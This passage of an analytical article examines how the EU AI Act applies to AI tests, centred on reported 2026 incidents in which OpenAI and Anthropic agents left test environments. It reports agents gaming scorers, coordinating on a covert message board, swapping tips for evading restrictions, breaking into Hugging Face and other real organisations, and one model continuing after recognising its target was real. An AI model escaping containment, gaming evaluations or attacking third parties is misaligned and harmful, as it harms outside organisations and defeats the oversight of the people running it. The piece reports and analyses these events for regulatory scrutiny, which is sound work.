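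The Commission's reading is probably the better one. Annex III alone doesn't settle whether a system is high-risk, because Article 6 excludes some listed systems that pose no significant risk. The argument against this reading is that Article 60 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can find hiring on that list without consulting Article 6. Real-world tests are also most useful to firms preparing for the high-risk rules, so it would be odd if the testing rules only took effect on the same day as those rules.

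If Article 60 has no effect in spring 2027, it can't prevent the supply of the tool to the chain from counting as placing it on the market. High-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the Omnibus recitals, one lawfully supplied unit is enough for a system to count as already on the market. A firm could therefore describe its 2027 trial as the tool's first release and keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment.

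This wouldn't help the firm in the example for long, since it would probably have to change the design to stop the discrimination. Employment and data protection law would also still apply to its 2027 trial. But on the Commission's reading, the AI Act wouldn't require either the firm or the chain to report the 27 rejections.

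## The agents that left their test environments in summer 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests the companies thought were sealed off and broke into outside organisations' systems. The firm in Porto, by contrast, tests its tool on real people deliberately and knows which authority to report to. The European Commission is considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have to show that the AI Act applies to a test that gets out of control. No court has considered that question.

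### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave messages for one another in shared internal software. They also found a way onto the internet, and from there into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

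Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

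Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer didn't check methods, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

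These figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

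OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's repairs happened to wipe the message board. The company restarted its tests without understanding what the board had been for, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt it. These events could matter in a legal case, because the Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

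### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model had broken into a real organisation in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

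Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The models were looking for fictional targets and attacked real ones instead.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It took credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

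Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models were mostly following the test's instructions. The distinction affects what the company needs to fix, but not the duties in Article 55. Those duties fall on the model's provider, so it matters little that Irregular supplied the environment.

### Which models were already on sale

Neither company's report gives the date on which any of these models became available in the EU. The following is known from other sources.

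| Model | What it did | On the EU market at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Drove the main break-in at Hugging Face | No, OpenAI never released it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset | Probably, but the exact date matters |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a company's database | Unclear, because Anthropic doesn't date this incident |
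| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Apparently not |

The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol relies on DIGITAL SME, a European association of smaller technology companies, which described the model as released and available in Europe. The association wrote this shortly before 2 August, so the AI Office would still have to check whether sales had begun by the second week of July.

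In April, the Commission said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU (Landauro, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency later got access to Mythos 5, but it isn't clear whether this counted as placing the model on the market, or whether it happened before the incident. Anthropic did not intend its research model for general release (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

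### When the Commission knew

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them of the incidents before making them public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, so the Commission knew by those dates at the latest. The companies' accounts don't mention telling any authority, and the exact days on which they informed the Commission are not public.

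Both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter. If the break-ins count as serious cybersecurity breaches, each company had five days to report after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and told the Commission by the next day, well within the limit.

Whether Anthropic met the deadline is less clear. It found the first suspicious transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline was 28 or 29 July. The company notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. If it told the Commission that day, it was in time, but if it waited until just before its announcement on 30 July, it may have been a day or two late. A briefing may also not count as the written report that the Code requires. One official said on 31 July that the companies would send more information.

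The Commission soon faced another case. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers and left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers made this public on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report that TNW cites.

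On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki and said such reports had to be precise about the measures a company intended to take (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). He also told reporters that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently", according to AFP.

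A month earlier, Küsters had warned that the next incident might become known only if a company chose to disclose it. Outsiders found the wiki case, which isn't much more reassuring. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release tests, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

### From voluntary documents to formal requests

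The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's announcement. By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but most of the recipients had no known part in those incidents.

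On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests with the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. The first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). They included a question about whether the companies' models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the requests' three topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. She didn't name any company.

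That same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

It isn't entirely clear when those requests went out. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October, but they could have been part of the August round and only become news in October. A separate round is more likely. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations in the EU, which would make no sense to ask in a letter to 30 companies.

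Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote about the report.

### What the Commission can demand

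Four articles of the Act set out what the Commission can do next.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information needed to assess compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through its programming interface or even its source code | The answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks |
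| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to answer the Commission's preliminary findings |

The move from voluntary documents to formal requests brought a new risk of fines. The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer to a request under Article 91, even if it never proves that the company broke any other rule. A company doesn't risk a fine just for volunteering an incomplete set of documents.

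Article 91 concerns providers of general-purpose models and their compliance, so a company might object that the Commission cannot ask about a model that has never been on the market. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in the EU, and the Commission could reply that it needs to know how they contain research models to judge how they manage the risks of the models they sell. That argument is fairly strong for shared test infrastructure and weaker for details of a research model's training.

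If the replies are still inadequate, the AI Office could use its powers under Article 92. It would first have to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access to a model, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. It could then have independent experts test the model, perhaps to see how readily it tries to leave an isolated environment.

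Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can restrict a model's access to the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that it cannot and that its strongest power is to fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the Office's powers in serious cases.

Article 93 supports Wilson Sonsini, since it names all three measures. But Scannell has a point about how they work. The Commission requests a measure from the provider and can fine a provider that refuses, but Article 93 doesn't let it switch off a model or block access itself. He adds that a restriction might achieve little if the model remains available on the internet. Restricting OpenAI's research model would achieve nothing, because nobody in Europe can buy it.

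Article 93 also has a gap, because the clause that lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can apparently make a provider reduce a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern.

The 3% limit sets the maximum fine for large developers. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fixed amount of €15 million is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The maximum of 7% of turnover mentioned in Foo's report for Reuters is for AI practices that the Act bans and doesn't apply to model providers.

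### What each side holds

Scannell says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews interviews. He does not think this is a good outcome, and he thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He told MLex that the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models, particularly on cybersecurity.

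A Commission official, who spoke to Euronews anonymously, agreed with part of this. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from the test and then affects the EU market, and thought this had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

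The facts behind the official's claim are not fully established. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. But the Commission formally asked the companies whether the breaches had affected any EU organisations, so it was apparently still gathering evidence when the official spoke. Anthropic hasn't named the three organisations its models entered or said where they are.

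The bigger problem with the official's legal argument is that an "impact on the EU market" isn't among the situations in which the Act applies under Article 2. Those include placing a model on the EU market, putting a system into service there, and using a system's output there. The AI Act has no general rule like the one in EU competition law, which covers some conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe.

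The official's phrase resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks with "a significant impact on the Union market". That definition determines which risks a provider must manage once it has duties under Article 55, but it doesn't give those duties to a company that would otherwise have none.

If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, it cannot have required the company to assess the risk of an escape beforehand. The official's theory could therefore support a duty to report the break-in and contain the agents, but it is a poor basis for punishing bad preparation. It would also make the company's duties depend on where the agents happened to go, so the same containment failure would be a matter for the AI Office if they broke into a server in Frankfurt but not in Ohio.

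Two others take positions between Scannell and the official. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that one can't read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP who helped negotiate the Act, thinks it should be enough for the most advanced models. But he wants the Commission to clarify the exemption quickly, and says legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover escapes. He thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it.

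### Four possible legal routes

To fine a company for the break-ins themselves, the Commission has to show that the research exemption doesn't cover the tests and that the company had a duty under the Act for the model involved. It could try to do so in at least four ways.

| Argument | Who has made it publicly |
|---|---|
| The escape put the agent into service | Nobody in detail. The Commission official's view comes closest, and Scannell rejects the argument. |
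| A version of the model was already on the market | DIGITAL SME, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The company failed to assess the risks, as Article 55 requires | Unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg |
| The escape turned the test into real-world testing | Nobody, although MLex has raised the question |

### The escape as putting into service

An agent is a model with tools, so it is plausibly an AI system. The research exemption ends when a company puts a system into service. If an agent's escape from its test environment counted as putting it into service, the duties for the model could also apply, through recital 97.

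However, the definition doesn't fit an escape, because it requires the provider to supply the system to somebody, or use it itself, for its *intended purpose*. OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face or send them there for its own use, and breaking into another company was not their intended purpose. Scannell calls the Commission's argument "a bit of a stretch", but it seems weaker than that.

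The virus comparison doesn't solve this problem. A laboratory that lets a virus escape may be liable for negligence, but nobody would say it had launched a product. Arguably, the exemption shouldn't protect a company whose agents have escaped into other people's systems, but even without the exemption, the Commission would still need a duty that applied.

### A model already on the market

The exemption covers only testing done before a model goes on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU by 8 July, OpenAI's tests of it that week were outside the exemption. OpenAI also had duties under Article 55 for that model, assuming it has systemic risk. This is the only one of the four arguments that doesn't require an unusual reading of the Act.

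OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced an exploit and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which may not amount to serious harm to property. The Next Web concludes that the Act's reporting duties may not apply to the internal model, which carried out most of the activity.

That objection affects the duty to report more than the other duties. A provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model on the market even if no serious incident has happened. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than customers get, in an environment from which agents had already escaped. The company could fairly reply that Article 55 requires adversarial testing and that such tests need the weaker safeguards, but a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities hardly excuses a failure to contain the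 test.

The Commission could also ask whether the research model is a separate model. In its guidelines, it treats any further work a provider does on a model as work on the same model. OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't say whether the two came from the same pre-training run. If they did, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, the Commission could argue that the research model was an unreleased version of a product on the market. Nobody seems to have made this argument in public. It would apply the guidelines more broadly than the Commission may have intended, since developers often make many experimental versions of one model, but the AI Office could find out whether the two models share a pre-training run by asking OpenAI.

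Anthropic's legal position depends almost entirely on when the Opus 4.7 test took place. Opus 4.7 caused the most serious of the three incidents by itself, so Anthropic couldn't blame an unreleased model. If the test took place after Opus 4.7 went on sale in the EU, the Commission would have a better case against Anthropic than against OpenAI, even though the Hugging Face break-in was far larger. If the test took place before then, the exemption would probably cover it.

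### A failure to assess the risks

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The argument relies on the word "development" in Article 55 and on the Commission's view that a provider must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life.

The Commission would have plenty of evidence. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already had such monitors in May but wasn't running them on these tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem would have surfaced sooner if someone had checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs during the tests. OpenAI stresses that some of this is clear only with hindsight, but it also had warnings in May and June.

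Even the Commission's broad view may not cover the research models. Its guidelines apply the duties from the start of pre-training to models that the company intends to place on the market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the one that drove the break-in. To cover that model, the Commission would have to argue, as it suggested to MLex, that internal use, including testing, can itself place a model on the market. But the law exempts testing until a model is on the market, so a court is unlikely to accept that argument unless the company had also used the model internally for something other than testing.

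A more modest version of the argument starts from the models each company sells. If OpenAI uses research models to develop its products, and tests both on the same infrastructure, its risk assessment for the products should cover what happens on that infrastructure. The Commission could then treat the break-in as evidence that OpenAI assessed the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol poorly, without having to apply the Act to the research model.

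The Code of Practice helps the Commission a little. Both companies promised in it to manage systemic risks during development, and its fixed list of these risks includes large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission cannot fine them for breaking a voluntary code, but it can ask why they didn't follow the methods they had chosen as a way to comply with Article 55.

### A real-world test that nobody planned

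The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company during a test has in some sense moved the test into the real world, and MLex notes that it is unclear how the Act applies in that case.

Anthropic's incidents fit this description better than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and find a hidden piece of information, and they tried to do that on real systems. The test ran on the open internet from the beginning, although nobody at Anthropic knew. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, left their assigned task, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task's scope.

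But the definition of real-world testing seems to require intent, since it covers tests outside the laboratory *with a view to* gathering reliable data. Neither company meant to test its models outside the laboratory, and Anthropic thought it was running a simulation. If carelessness were enough, a company could conduct a real-world test without knowing it, and would then have had no chance to meet the conditions for one, such as obtaining consent.

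Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little effect by itself. The companies would lose the exemption, but the Commission would still have to find a duty that applied to the model. Article 60 doesn't contain one, because it regulates only real-world tests of high-risk systems, and looking for weaknesses in software isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. The argument is mainly useful in support of another. For example, if the Commission showed that internal use had placed a research model on the market, it could cite the real-world testing rule to stop the company from relying on the exemption.

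### Break-ins that came before the power to fine

All these break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines took effect. The duties in Article 55 had already applied for almost a year. EU law doesn't normally allow an authority to impose a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission could probably still find that a company had broken the Act in July, but a fine for that alone would be open to challenge.

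The Commission has a stronger case for fining failures that continued after 2 August. If a company still had an inadequate risk assessment for a model on the EU market later that month, the failure would be recent enough to fine. The same goes for the companies' replies to the formal requests, all of which came after the power to fine began. The date on which OpenAI sent the wiki report could matter, but the Commission hasn't disclosed it.

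The Commission may also prefer an agreement. Under Article 93, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Both companies have already announced stricter isolation and monitoring of their tests, so they could offer much of this at little extra cost. An agreement would give the Commission enforceable containment rules within months, whereas a contested fine could take years in court. But an agreement would leave Scannell's objection unresolved, and the next company whose agents escaped from a test could raise it again.
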